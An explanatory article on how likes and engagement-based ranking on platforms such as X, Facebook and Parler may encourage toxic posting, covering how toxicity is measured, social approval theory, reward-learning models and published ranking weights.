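# Social approval, engagement-based ranking and toxic behaviour on social media

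## Toxic posts, approval signals and ranked feeds

Social media platforms such as X (formerly Twitter), Facebook and Reddit let people react to one another's posts with likes, shares and replies. Authors see these reactions, usually as a count under the post, and most large platforms also use them in software that chooses which posts to show other people. If hostile posts collect more reactions than mild ones, the counts may encourage their authors to post more of the same, while the software shows the posts to more people. Researchers in communication, psychology and computer science have studied parts of this process, most often on Twitter, and they disagree about how much of it happens.

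### Kinds of hostile post

Toxicity is the broadest term in use. The standard definition comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built the most popular tool for measuring toxicity. Its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave the discussion. "Only a moron puts cream in carbonara, log off" would qualify.

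Hate speech is a narrower term. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, use it for messages that express or promote hatred of people because of their religion, race, gender or other identity. An example, with an invented nationality, is "Never rent to Northlanders, they all steal." Incivility is language that most people would find disrespectful, whether or not it attacks an identity. An example is "The minister's speech was drivel from start to finish," which would make few readers leave a discussion.

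Moral outrage is anger at someone who has broken a moral rule, often with a call for punishment. A post can express it without insults, as in "He cut off the heating with a newborn in the flat. Shameful. The council must fine him." *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of moral psychology online, describes the urge to punish wrongdoers as an evolved response that served people well in small groups.

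The categories overlap, but a result for one does not carry over to another, because a study of each counts different posts. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite a test in which Gervais and colleagues compared toxicity scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of incivility. The highest F1 score at any cut-off was 0.33. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that a tool flags with the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil. A tool would score 0.33 if it flagged a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had already judged toxicity models inadequate for measuring incivility in news.

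Hate speech is also distinct from incivility. *Beyond Hate* (2026) compared the "hateful" labels in a well-known collection of memes with finer labels for intolerance and incivility. The hateful label correlated at 0.40 with racism, at 0.06 with aspersions (disparaging remarks about someone), and not at all with intolerance of political opponents. A study of "hate" that used such labels would therefore miss much of what people mean by partisan hostility.

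Audiences may also respond differently to each kind of toxic post. An outraged post, unlike an insult about someone's cooking, offers sympathisers a cause to join. Most platforms forbid hate speech but tolerate rudeness, so the hateful posts that stay up long enough to collect likes may not be typical.

Jigsaw defines toxic comments as ones that make people leave, whereas the worry about ranked feeds is that hostile posts hold people's attention. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the same post can repel some readers and engage others, and that a definition of toxic text should therefore not include its effect on readers.

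### Measuring toxicity

The simplest way to measure toxicity is to have a program count the words in a post that appear on a list of insults, slurs and swear words. Anyone can check the result, but this method counts "what a stupid mistake I made" as hostile and misses "people like you should stay indoors".

Most recent studies instead use a classifier, a model trained on comments that people have rated. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. It scores a comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and separately for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun measurements made with it.

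The most widely used open alternative to Perspective is Detoxify, a software library from the company Unitary. Unitary trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised, so agreement between Detoxify and Perspective is weak evidence that either is right.

Both tools rely on human raters. According to the documentation for one Detoxify model, Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, up to ten people labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 people rated social media comments, and raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments. Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, later compared Perspective's scores with those ratings and found a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.78 for Civil Comments, a set of reader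 comments that Jigsaw had used to train Perspective. Part of the gap arises because the first dataset had five raters per comment instead of ten, which makes the average rating noisier, but the size of the gap also suggests that Perspective works best on comments like those it was trained on.

Researchers increasingly ask general-purpose language models to rate toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration on X, had models rate toxicity from 1 to 5 because Perspective estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. The ratings correlated reasonably well with human ones. This method also lets researchers write their own definition of toxicity. Motte, studying tweets by members of Congress, gave a model a definition that explicitly excludes respectful criticism, an important exclusion in a study of politicians. The drawback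 is that the ratings depend on the wording of the prompt, so another team using a different prompt will measure something slightly different.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Perspective's documentation presents a comment's toxicity score as the share of readers who would perceive it as toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) gives the example of a score of 0.7, which means that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hanley and Durumeric count a tweet as toxic if it scores above 0.5, because most raters would have called it toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a comment that scores 0.5 is not half as toxic as one that scores 1, and a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that half the readers miss.

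Even this reading is only nominal, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments in which half were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point this out and note that no real platform has that mix. Suppose a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic in such an even mix. On a platform where one post in twenty is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 19, or about a one in three chance that the post is toxic. The score is still useful for putting posts in order, but estimating what share of a platform's posts are toxic requires a separate check by people. Cut-offs also vary. A reply on Detoxify's GitHub page suggests 0.7 as a starting point, and a study that uses it will report fewer toxic posts than one that uses 0.5 on the same data.

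Changes to Perspective over time also pose a serious problem for any claim that users *become* more hostile. Jigsaw retrained the tool without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard collection of text snippets with a later version. About 10,000 snippets changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) mainly uses ratings by the language model GPT-4.1, which show politicians becoming less civil. Perspective scores reproduce the differences between parties but show no trend over time, which the study attributes to Perspective's instability. A study can avoid this problem by scoring all its posts in one batch with one version of the tool.

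### Known errors

Classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of certain dialects. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English through one of Unitary's models, which gave them average toxicity scores of 0.28 and 0.15 respectively. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless and used another model to sort them by dialect, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in content. Better evidence shows that human raters are part of the cause. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in.

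Quotation causes a different mistake, because people who object to a hateful claim often repeat it first. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested tools on replies that experts had written to rebut hate speech. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the rebuttals as hateful and missed 37% of the hateful statements themselves. GPT-4 flagged about 9% of the rebuttals. The error may not matter much in some datasets. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), average toxicity hardly changed when quoted passages were removed from such replies and common slurs were replaced with a neutral word.

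Toxicity classifiers also misjudge sarcasm and self-mockery, because a single word can determine the score. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, but only 0.05% without "stupid". The Hugging Face documentation for a classifier of programmers' comments likewise warns of false positives on sarcasm. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also makes the opposite error, systematically missing veiled hate that depends on background knowledge.

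Newer systems still make these errors. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual moderation models, on pairs of similar-looking sentences in which one is harmful and the other is not. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

Classifier errors distort some comparisons more than others. If a classifier overrates the toxicity of a user's dialect by a constant amount, the error largely cancels out when a study compares that user's posts from one week to the next, but not when it compares different users. People who share a dialect tend to follow one another, so this error alone could make toxicity appear to cluster in a network. A user who quotes a slur to condemn it may also appear to have picked up toxic behaviour from others.

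### What a reaction tells the author

Reactions to a post differ in how strongly they signal to its author that somebody liked it (endorsement) and in how much they directly expose new readers to it (rebroadcast). Studies of approval need to distinguish the two.

| Reaction | Endorsement | Rebroadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Like or upvote | Yes, with few exceptions | None directly |
| Plain repost | Usually | Yes, to the reposter's followers |
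| Quote (a repost with a comment added) | Depends on the comment | Yes, with the comment attached |
| Reply | Depends on the reply | Little |

Likes and plain reposts are clearer signals of approval than replies and quote posts, though some people repost things to expose them. Replies can be supportive or abusive, and a reply count does not distinguish between the two. A quote post that reads "look at this fool" spreads the original post while condemning it. A ranking system may treat all four reactions as signs of interest, so a post can gain reach from reactions that give its author no approval. Clicks and viewing time can also add reach, and the author can learn even less from them about what readers thought.

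Platforms also differ in whether readers can show disapproval with a click. On Parler, a lightly moderated site popular with American conservatives until early 2021, readers could upvote or downvote comments but could only upvote posts. Markowitz and Taylor note that people who posted there received either a reward or no reward. They could not tell from the count whether silent readers disapproved of a post or were just uninterested.

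### Chronological and ranked feeds

In a chronological feed, users see posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, regardless of how many likes or replies each post has. In an engagement-based feed, a model predicts how likely each user is to like, reply to or otherwise react to each post, and the platform combines those predictions into a score that sets the order. Many ranked feeds also include posts from accounts the user does not follow. Switching between these feeds can therefore change both which authors a person sees and the order of their posts, so comparing the feeds does not by itself show which change mattered.

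### The proposed loop

The idea that approval and ranking together breed hostility is really a chain of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Hostile posts draw engagement. A test has to compare like with like, because a famous senator collects more reactions than a dentist does whatever either of them writes.
2. Ranking spreads hostile posts. A feed full of hostility may only reflect the accounts a person follows, so the evidence has to compare what people see under ranking with what they would have seen under a stated alternative.
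3. Authors receive more approval as a result. Wider reach could just as well bring angry replies from strangers.
4. Authors respond by posting more hostility. People who get many likes for hostile posts may simply be more hostile people, so the useful comparison is between one author's behaviour after more approval than usual and after less. An experiment that assigns the approval at random is better still.
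5. Connected users copy the behaviour. The rival explanation is homophily, in which hostile people seek each other out. Jiang (2024), in *Socially-Informed Content Analysis of Online Human Behavior*, explains that both processes leave the same trace, a network in which similar people sit close together, and that observational data cannot in general separate them.

The first four claims form the loop itself, and copying extends it from one author to many. The loop does not require ranking, because an author's own followers can supply the likes in a chronological feed. In that case, ranking would strengthen an existing loop.

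The effects in a feedback loop multiply, so the loop as a whole can be weaker than its weakest step. In an invented example, a 10% rise in an author's hostility brings 5% more engagement, which brings 4% more views, which bring 2% more likes, which raise the author's later hostility by 0.2%. A large enough study might detect each of these effects, yet the final increase in hostility is only a fiftieth of the original one. If likes had no effect on what the author posts next, there would be no feedback, however strongly the platform favoured hostile posts. Those posts would still reach more people, which is a separate harm.

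## Why approval might encourage toxic posting

Likes can encourage hostile posts only if the people posting care what readers think. Someone who insults a stranger purely to hurt them has little reason to care about likes from anyone else. But the communication researcher Joseph Walther argues that people who post hate mostly write for one another and want praise. He calls this the social approval theory of online hate. His 2022 review, *Social media and online hate*, contains an early version of the theory, and his *Making a Case for a Social Processes Approach to Online Hate* (2025) sets out the evidence for seeing hate as a group activity.

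### Hate written for other haters

According to UCSB's *New Research 2023* (2023), an announcement from Walther's research centre, the early version of the theory held that people post hateful messages mainly to attract likes, comments, followers and other signs of admiration, and that they also think it is fun.

Much of Walther's evidence concerns who is likely to read the posts. White supremacists write "88" to mean "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and many of the people they vilify would not recognise the code. They also gather on sites that their targets have little reason to visit, such as the white nationalist forum Stormfront, which by its own count hosts over 13 million posts. Some members face stigma for their views offline but feel accepted on the forum, and some remember one another's birthdays.

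Approval may also motivate attacks on individuals, although this is less obvious because the attackers clearly want the victim to see the abuse. In a typical raid, a user of the message board 4chan posts a link to a YouTube video, and other users fill its comments with insults. Some then return to 4chan to boast, which Walther takes as a sign that they were performing for one another as well as tormenting the victim.

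People who post hate on sites such as Stormfront may be there because moderators drove them off larger platforms, and they might rather insult their targets directly. Walther replies that they keep posting where few targets will ever look, which would be pointless if they only wanted to cause hurt. This is a good reason to think they have another motive, but that motive need not be praise. They might also post for company, to swap news or to let off steam. Walther's examples also come largely from committed extremists and organised attackers, and someone who insults a stranger under a recipe video may not be seeking anyone's approval.

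### What the theory predicts

Walther published a fuller statement of the theory in 2024, with six propositions. Markowitz and Taylor, who tested parts of it on Parler, describe three predictions about how reactions change what an author posts later:

- The more approval authors receive for hateful messages, the more such messages they post.
- More approval also makes the later messages more extreme, because extremity may attract further praise.
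- Disapproval, such as a downvote or a critical reply, has no direct effect. It leads to more hate only when approval from onlookers accompanies it.

Markowitz and Taylor word the condition about onlookers in two ways. In one version, the author's admirers respond to the criticism with extra praise, which rewards the author. In the other, onlookers upvote the criticism itself, which publicly humiliates the author. The first version fits the rest of the theory better, and also fits a warning in the UCSB announcement that public interventions may backfire by becoming "badges of dishonor".

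Walther, quoted by Markowitz and Taylor, defines approval in this theory as "praise, affirmation, congratulations, reciprocation, and the like", so a reply that joins in with the abuse also counts as approval. A study that measures only likes will therefore miss some of it.

The theory also claims both that people post hate to gain approval and that the approval they receive affects what they post later. Either claim could be true without the other. People might post hate for praise but receive a steady amount of it, so their behaviour would not change. Others might start posting out of anger, without thinking of an audience, and continue because they enjoy the likes. Studies of likes and later posts can test the effect of approval, but they reveal little about why anyone started. In a December 2023 article for The Conversation, Walther says that the theory explains only why people express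 hate online, not how they come to hate others.

Approval might make people's posts more extreme by changing what they believe as well as what they expect to gain from posting. Walther describes a study in which people retweeted a false and damaging story about a politician from the opposing party. The more hearts their retweet received, the more they came to dislike the politician. If that happens with hateful posts, someone could become more hostile even on a platform where extreme posts earn no more likes than moderate ones.

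### How likes could teach people to be hostile

The theory's main mechanism is operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action change how likely someone is to repeat it. The standard example is a rat that presses a lever more often after the lever has delivered food. Similarly, the theory predicts that people whose hateful posts receive likes will become more likely to post hateful content again.

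Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a simple formula:

V_new = V_old + a(R − V_old)

V_old is the number of likes a user expects, R is the number that arrives, and V_new is the number the user expects next time. The learning rate, a, is between 0 and 1 and sets how far one result shifts the expectation. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, or how many more or fewer likes arrived than the user expected.

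Suppose a user with a learning rate of 0.2 expects 10 likes and gets 30. The prediction error is 20, so the user's expectation rises by a fifth of that, to 14. If the next two posts also get 30 likes, the expectation rises to 17.2 and then to about 19.8. Each increase is smaller than the last because the gap between 30 and the expected number of likes shrinks.

Approval therefore matters relative to what a user expects. Thirty likes would leave expectations unchanged for a user who was used to 30, but would lower them from 50 to 46 for a user who was used to 50. A study that compared posts with many likes to posts with few would mix up these users. Jiang, Luceri and colleagues tried to avoid this in their study of Twitter, *Social approval and network homophily as motivators of online toxicity* (2024). Their model accounted for how many likes a user's posts typically received, according to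 USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the lead author studied.

The formula alone doesn't explain toxicity, because a user who expects more likes might just post more of everything. To learn to be hostile, the user must keep separate expectations for hostile and mild posts, and their hostile posts must get more likes than their mild ones. If both expectations start at 10 likes and only a hostile post gets 30, the expectation for hostile posts rises to 14 while the one for mild posts stays at 10, which gives the user a reason to choose hostility. If mild posts also start getting 30 likes, perhaps because the account has gained followers, both expectations rise together and the user has no new reason to be hostile.

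The formula does not specify how long the learning takes. Markowitz and Taylor point out that users may write their next message before they have seen the likes on the last one, and that approval might have to build up over weeks before it changes behaviour. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. If likes have no effect on the next post, a supporter can test the next week or the next three months instead, and testing enough periods may produce a positive result by chance.

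### Evidence that people learn from likes

The best-known test of reward learning on social media concerns when people post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by about 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Their model is a more elaborate relative of the formula above, and its users choose how long to wait between posts. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without likes, which costs more when likes are plentiful. The model's prediction error is

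R − C/t − Mt

where t is the time since the last post, C is how much effort posting takes, and M is the user's running estimate of the average reward. The wait that best balances the two costs is the square root of C/M, so a fourfold rise in the average reward halves the ideal wait.

On Instagram, the learning model described about 70% of users better than a model in which likes had no effect. Users waited about 18% less time between posts (roughly eight hours less) when their estimated reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%.

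Likes and posting could rise together for other reasons, such as a busy gardening season, so Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 people posted memes as often as they wanted and received likes that appeared to come from other participants. Each person got 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. They waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, which shows that likes can affect how often people post, at least over a few minutes.

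Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, studied the question with data from 2,696 Twitter users. Their learning model uses the formula above and sets the average wait between posts at a constant divided by the expected number of likes. For the user whose expectation rose from 10 to 14 likes, a typical wait of 2 days would fall to about 1.4. They also tested a version with habit, in which people tend to keep to their recent pace whatever response they get. If habit and learning had equal weight and the habitual wait was still 2 days, the new wait would be about 1.7 days.

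The model combining learning and habit fitted the data better than the alternatives, including Lindström and colleagues' model. The direct effect of learning was reliable but small. When a post got one standard deviation more likes than its author's recent average, the waiting time before the next post changed by only about 0.03 standard deviations. People who posted often relied more on habit. If the same is true of hostile posting, likes might help to establish it in heavy users but do less to sustain it, and removing likes would then affect it only slowly.

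Neither study measured toxicity. Lindström and colleagues modelled the timing of posts, not their content, and Turner and colleagues treated all posts as the same kind of action. A person could learn from likes to post more often without learning what to post. These results make the theory's mechanism plausible, but they cannot show that approval makes anyone more hostile.

### Rival explanations

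Some people may post toxic content because of their personality. Markowitz and Taylor cite research that links online trolling and hate to sadism and other unpleasant personality traits. If personality alone explained toxic posting, reactions would not affect what a person posted next. Hostile people might still get more likes, but only because they attract hostile followers.

Walther argues against this account with an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on 667 people recruited online. Participants who were put in a bad mood and shown abusive comments were much more likely to write abuse themselves. The result shows that circumstances matter, but not that personality is irrelevant. The two explanations can also work together, since people with a cruel streak may be the most likely to write a first hateful post and discover that others like it.

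Social identity theory instead explains hateful posts through group membership. People take pride in the groups they belong to and tend to look down on outsiders, so a hateful post can be a way of declaring membership. Walther objects that, on a strict reading of the theory, this doesn't require a response from anyone else, because the person posting would feel more like a member whether or not anyone clicked "like".

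A looser version of the group account treats likes as information about group norms, the unwritten rules on what members may say. A fellow member's like on a hostile post suggests that hostility is acceptable, and if the people who click are unrepresentative, the author may overestimate how acceptable it is (misperceived legitimisation). This version is hard to distinguish from social approval theory because both predict more hostility after many likes. They differ over likes on other people's posts, which are just as informative about the group's rules but bring the onlooker no praise. The source of a reaction should also matter more under the group account. Dislikes from fellow members would discourage an author, while dislikes from opponents might feel like an attack on the group and provoke more hostility.

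According to the need-threat account, being ignored or rejected threatens basic needs, such as the need to belong, and people may lash out in response. Silence and dislikes would then provoke hostility and likes would not, which is nearly the opposite of what Walther's account predicts. *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (2025) tested both accounts on Gab, a lightly moderated platform, and reported results that challenge each.

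Walther suggests that platforms might try shadow banning, which hides a user's posts from everyone else without telling the user. If people post hate for approval, they should lose interest when their posts get no reactions. But if being ignored makes people hostile, shadow banning could make them more so.

Walther's social approval theory and the simple learning formula also make different predictions about dislikes. Under the formula, if each dislike counts as minus one like, a user who expects 10 likes and gets 10 dislikes will expect only 6 likes next time, and should post less of the same. Walther's theory predicts that dislikes have no direct effect. Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which negative ratings led people to write worse posts, contrary to the learning account, and suggest that a wish to retaliate may play a part.

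The table compares the predictions for an author who has just posted something hostile. "Many likes" means more likes than that author usually gets. The entries for personality and social identity are inferences from general theories that predate the like button.

| Explanation | After many likes | After no response | After dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social approval theory | More hostile and more extreme | Less hostile, if the author expected approval | No direct effect; more hostile if onlookers add approval |
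| Simple reward learning | More hostile, if mild posts earn less | Less hostile, if the author expected likes | Less hostile |
| Hostile personality | No change | No change | No change |
| Social identity, strict reading | Little change | Little change | More hostile if the dislikes seem to threaten the group |
| Group norms | More hostile if the likes come from fellow members | Little change | Less hostile if from fellow members; possibly more if from opponents |
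| Need-threat | No increase | More hostile | More hostile |

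## What platforms rank for: published code and internal documents

How many likes a post gets depends partly on how many people see it, which a ranking system helps determine on most large platforms. Companies usually keep these systems secret. The main exceptions are X, which has published much of its code, and Facebook, whose former employee Frances Haugen leaked a large set of internal documents in 2021.

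### From candidate posts to a feed

The guide *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read X's August 2026 code with the help of AI, describes what happens when someone opens the app. Most ranked feeds work in a broadly similar way.

1. **Gather.** The system collects a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. **Predict.** A model estimates how likely this particular user is to react to each post in each of about sixty ways, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author.
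3. **Multiply and add.** The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which gives the post a score.
4. **Adjust and sort.** It lowers some scores, for instance when one author has several posts in the running, and keeps the 50 posts with the highest scores.
5. **Filter.** It removes posts that break its visibility rules and shows the user 35 of the rest.

The third step is the core of engagement-based ranking:

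score = Σ w_a × P(a)

P(a) is the predicted probability of reaction a, and w_a is its weight. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. The reply has ten times the weight, but the like is ten times as probable, so the two reactions contribute equally.

The weights in the code apply to predictions about one viewer, not to a running count of reactions, and descriptions of the code often miss this. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, writes that copying a post's link is worth 40 times as much as a like, but 40 is only the ratio of the two weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rejects the popular claim that one report to the moderators cancels out 468 likes for the same reason.

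Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the formula's predictions, which can be right or wrong, from its weights, which are the company's judgement of how much each reaction should matter. They also point out that the score is a sum, so enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. A post that few people will like can therefore score well if it provokes enough replies, and the formula gives insulting replies the same weight as grateful ones.

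Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful reactions, because writing one takes more effort than clicking a heart. In their collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 46% of the engagement on tweets that linked to credible sources and 33% on tweets that linked to unreliable ones. A high weight on replies could therefore favour reliable news, but it could also favour posts that start fights, since insults are quick to type.

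### The weights X has published

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. According to Li and Gao, the system gathered about 1,500 tweets for each request, roughly half of them from followed accounts. A simple model narrowed the pool, and a neural network called the Heavy Ranker then predicted how the user would react to the remaining tweets.

Twitter also disclosed the weights. On the day of the release, a reply had a weight of 27, according to a tweet by the data scientist Jeff Allen reproduced in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Li and Gao give the figure as 13.5. Twitter probably changed it in between, because the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* mentions that the company had already updated the file once. The largest positive weight, 75,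 went to replies that the tweet's author would respond to. Negative feedback had a weight of −74 and a report −369, according to Twitter's documentation as quoted by PostEverywhere, a marketing blog.

X replaced this system and published the new one in January 2026. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the code again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and X adapted it from the language model Grok. xAI, Musk's AI company, states in its documentation, *X algorithm*, that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb. Phoenix learns from users' behaviour what each person tends to react to. If it favours hostile posts, it does so because people react to them, as the code contains no instruction to promote anger.

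The final score is still a weighted sum, but X did not publish the new weights until 13 August 2026. That release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table compares the main new weights with those from 2023.

| Predicted reaction | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
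| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | Not listed separately | 5 |
| Copying the link | Not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, together with mutes and blocks | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | See above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | See above | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

Replies therefore count for much less than they did in 2023, but still ten times as much as a like. A block lowers a post's score less than a mute does. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code's comments partly explain this: the weights also allow for how common each action is, and rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the score.

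After calculating the sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which limits how far a hostile post spreads beyond its author's followers. It applies the same discount to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow, so an insult in a reply is less likely to reach the feed than one in an original post. If a post's predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below every post with a positive balance.

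X has kept changing the weights. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, lists the latest values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. By early December 2026, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had fallen from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. X had also started to label posts that solicit replies, and according to X's description, these posts get no credit for the replies they are likely to attract.

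Two other details in Mick's list concern hostility. When X labels a post as an insult aimed at people, it removes the post from the main feed of anyone who does not follow the author. Followers, who are the people most likely to approve, can still see it. X has also written, but not switched on, a rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it gets more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes or unusually many clicks on its link. X's engineers named this "negativity" in the code, so they apparently suspect that people often spread posts they do not like.

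In October 2026, Musk announced two more changes to X's recommendations. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. That move seems to have been partial at most, since predicted likes and replies still added to a post's score in December, according to Mick's figures.

### The fault of July 2026

Weights only partly determine who sees a post. In July 2026, X fixed a fault in its recommendation system that may have helped fill the main feed with posts from accounts users did not follow. MediaPost's *X* (2026) called the fault a possible factor in the app's volatility and suggested the fix might make X less of a "battleground".

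The suggestion is plausible. Followers have chosen to hear from an author, but strangers include people whom the author's views will infuriate, and a formula that rewards replies counts their angry responses in the post's favour. However, the extra posts from strangers could also have been harmless, such as recipes and football clips, so the fault alone doesn't show that people saw more hostility.

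At almost the same time, X also began to favour posts from people who follow each other, according to Hutchinson's *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (2026), published two days before the MediaPost article. The August code does this by raising the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for an original post by a mutual follower. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of the repair and the boost when comparing the June and August feeds. Results from before July also come from a feed that may have contained more posts from strangers than X intended.

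### A friendly post against a hostile one

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the weights. A ranking system has to choose between showing a user a friendly post, which they are more likely to enjoy, and a hostile one, which they are more likely to argue with. "Negative feedback" here means clicking "not interested".

| | Friendly post | Hostile post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
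| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of negative feedback | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Score with 2023 weights, likes and replies only | 0.185 | 0.425 |
| The same, with negative feedback | 0.111 | 0.055 |
| Score with August 2026 weights, likes and replies only | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| The same, with negative feedback | 0.057 | −0.046 |

With the 2023 weights and no penalty, the hostile post scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425, more than twice the friendly post's score. The penalty subtracts 74 × 0.005 = 0.37 from the hostile post's score, so the friendly post ranks higher. The August 2026 weights produce the same reversal.

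With the August weights, the hostile post ranks higher only if its chance of negative feedback is below about 0.26%, or roughly one viewer in 400. Most people who dislike a post just scroll past it, which may leave a model little evidence of their dislike, while an argument in the replies is much easier to detect.

The penalty also varies by viewer, because the model makes a separate prediction for each one. Suppose another user shares the hostile author's grudge and has a 10% chance of liking the post, a 3% chance of replying and a 0.05% chance of clicking "not interested". With the August weights, the hostile post scores 0.178 for this user, about three times the friendly post's score if the predicted chances for the friendly post stay the same. The penalty would therefore keep the hostile post away from people who would object to it, but users who share the grudge would still see it.

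That is good for the first user, who sees less abuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed Twitter's high weight on negative feedback because it lets users teach the system what they do not want. But if approval encourages hostility, a system that finds a hostile author a sympathetic audience could make that author more hostile, even as fewer people see something they hate.

### More views bring more likes

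Ranking can also increase the approval an author receives without changing anyone's opinion of the post. If 2% of viewers like a post, showing it to 5,000 people instead of 1,000 raises its likes from 20 to 100.

In the learning formula from the previous section, an author with a learning rate of 0.2 who expected 20 likes and received 100 would expect 36 next time. The formula does not account for why the extra likes arrived. X displays each post's view count, so an author could work out that the share of viewers who liked the post had stayed at 2%, but this takes more thought than enjoying the higher number of likes.

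The like rate will probably fall as a post spreads, because strangers tend to be less sympathetic than followers. If it fell to 1%, 5,000 views would still bring 50 likes. The author would get fewer than the original 20 likes only if the rate fell below 0.4%. Wider reach can therefore bring more likes even when most new readers are indifferent or annoyed, although it will also bring more angry replies.

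More likes can in turn bring more views. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Twitter's 2023 model used a tweet's first reactions to help predict later ones. In the current system, according to Mick, early likes help determine whether X tests a new post on strangers if the account has fewer than 50,000 followers. A small group of enthusiastic followers can therefore help a post reach more people.

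The extra likes encourage hostility only if an author's hostile posts gain more of them than the mild ones do. That can happen even if ranking multiplies every post's views by five, as long as the hostile posts were already getting more likes. If a hostile post went from 20 likes to 100 and a mild one from 15 to 75, the gap between them would grow from 5 likes to 25.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

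X's code shows which weights the company chose. The Facebook documents also show what employees thought happened when their company changed its weights.

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions", mostly between friends and family, over passive reading and watching. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the scoring system behind this change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the leaked documents. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. The company multiplied these points by a factor based on how close the two people were. When Twitter published its own formula five years later, Allen remarked on how similar it was.

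The change was meant to encourage conversations with friends, which seemed better for people than watching videos in silence, and comments are a natural way to measure that. But people also comment when they are angry. Facebook's researchers warned in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they published. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

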